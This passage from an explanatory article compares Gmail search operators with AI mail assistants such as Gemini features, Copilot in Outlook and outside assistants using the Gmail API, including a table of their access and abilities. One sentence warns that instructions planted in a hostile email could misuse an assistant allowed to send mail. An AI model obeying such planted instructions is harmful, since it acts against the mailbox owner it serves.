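(Some services copy a person's mail in advance and build their own index. They can then use embeddings too, but the user has a second copy of the mailbox to worry about, and an answer can be out of date if the copy is.)

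The main drawback is the access the user has to give. Permission to read mail through the API normally covers the whole mailbox, not just the emails about plumbers, and the text of any email the assistant reads goes to another company under that company's terms. Woodward calls it "a key differentiator" that Gemini's users don't have to send their data elsewhere. He is right, though Google has an obvious interest in making this point. If the user also lets the assistant send mail, instructions planted in a hostile email could do more damage than they could through an AI Overview.

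### When operators are still better

Suppose the business owner is preparing a tax return and needs all twelve monthly PDF invoices that Sandbox Supplies sent in 2025. If an AI search had an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it would find all twelve only 28% of the time (0.9¹² = 0.28), and the owner wouldn't know which month was missing.

The owner can use search operators by typing `from:accounts@sandbox.example filename:pdf after:2025/01/01 before:2026/01/01`. The first limits the search to the supplier's address (an invented one here), the second to emails with a PDF attached, and the last two to 2025. Gmail lists every matching conversation, without using a model to filter them by relevance.

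The search can still miss an invoice if the supplier sent it from another address or as a link. But the owner can see which conditions they set and loosen them one at a time. Removing `filename:pdf` brings in the invoices that came as links. Adding `in:anywhere` includes spam and deleted mail, according to Google's *Refine searches in Gmail*, so it could recover an invoice wrongly marked as spam.

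Operators can express precise conditions that are awkward to put into a question. For example, `invoice AROUND 5 overdue` finds emails with the two words within five words of each other, and `older_than:1y larger:10M` finds large, old emails to delete. But a search that excludes starred mail with `-is:starred` can still return a conversation that contains a starred message, because Google shows the whole conversation if any message in it is unstarred.

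For the tax return, the owner would do better to collect the invoices with search operators before asking Gemini to add anything up, if they ask it at all.

| Tool | What it searches | Whose index | Links to emails | Follow-ups | Can act | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overview in Gmail search | Gmail; possibly other Workspace apps in work accounts | Google's | Yes | None described | No | Paid plan, two smart-feature settings |
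| Gemini side panel | Gmail, Drive, Calendar | Google's | Not specified | Yes, until refresh | Drafts mail, creates events | Eligible plan; disappearing for some US subscribers |
| Ask Gemini in Drive | Chosen threads and files, or all of Workspace | Google's | Yes, by sentence | Yes, saved | None described for mail | AI Pro or higher, or an eligible work plan |
| Personal Intelligence | Gmail, Photos, YouTube, Search | Google's | Usually | Yes | Creates events, tasks and notes | Opt-in; free in the US |
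| Gmail Live | Gmail | Google's | Yes | Yes, spoken | None described | Paid plan, phone app |
| Copilot in Outlook | Primary Outlook mailbox; also files and Teams at work | Microsoft's | Yes | Yes | Archives, deletes, sets rules | Copilot license, Exchange Online |
| Outside assistant using the Gmail API | Gmail | Google's, through keyword searches | Varies | Yes | Only with extra permission | Permission to read the mailbox |
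| Search with operators | Gmail, including spam and trash on request | Google's | Lists the emails themselves | User edits the search | User can archive or delete in bulk | Any Gmail account |
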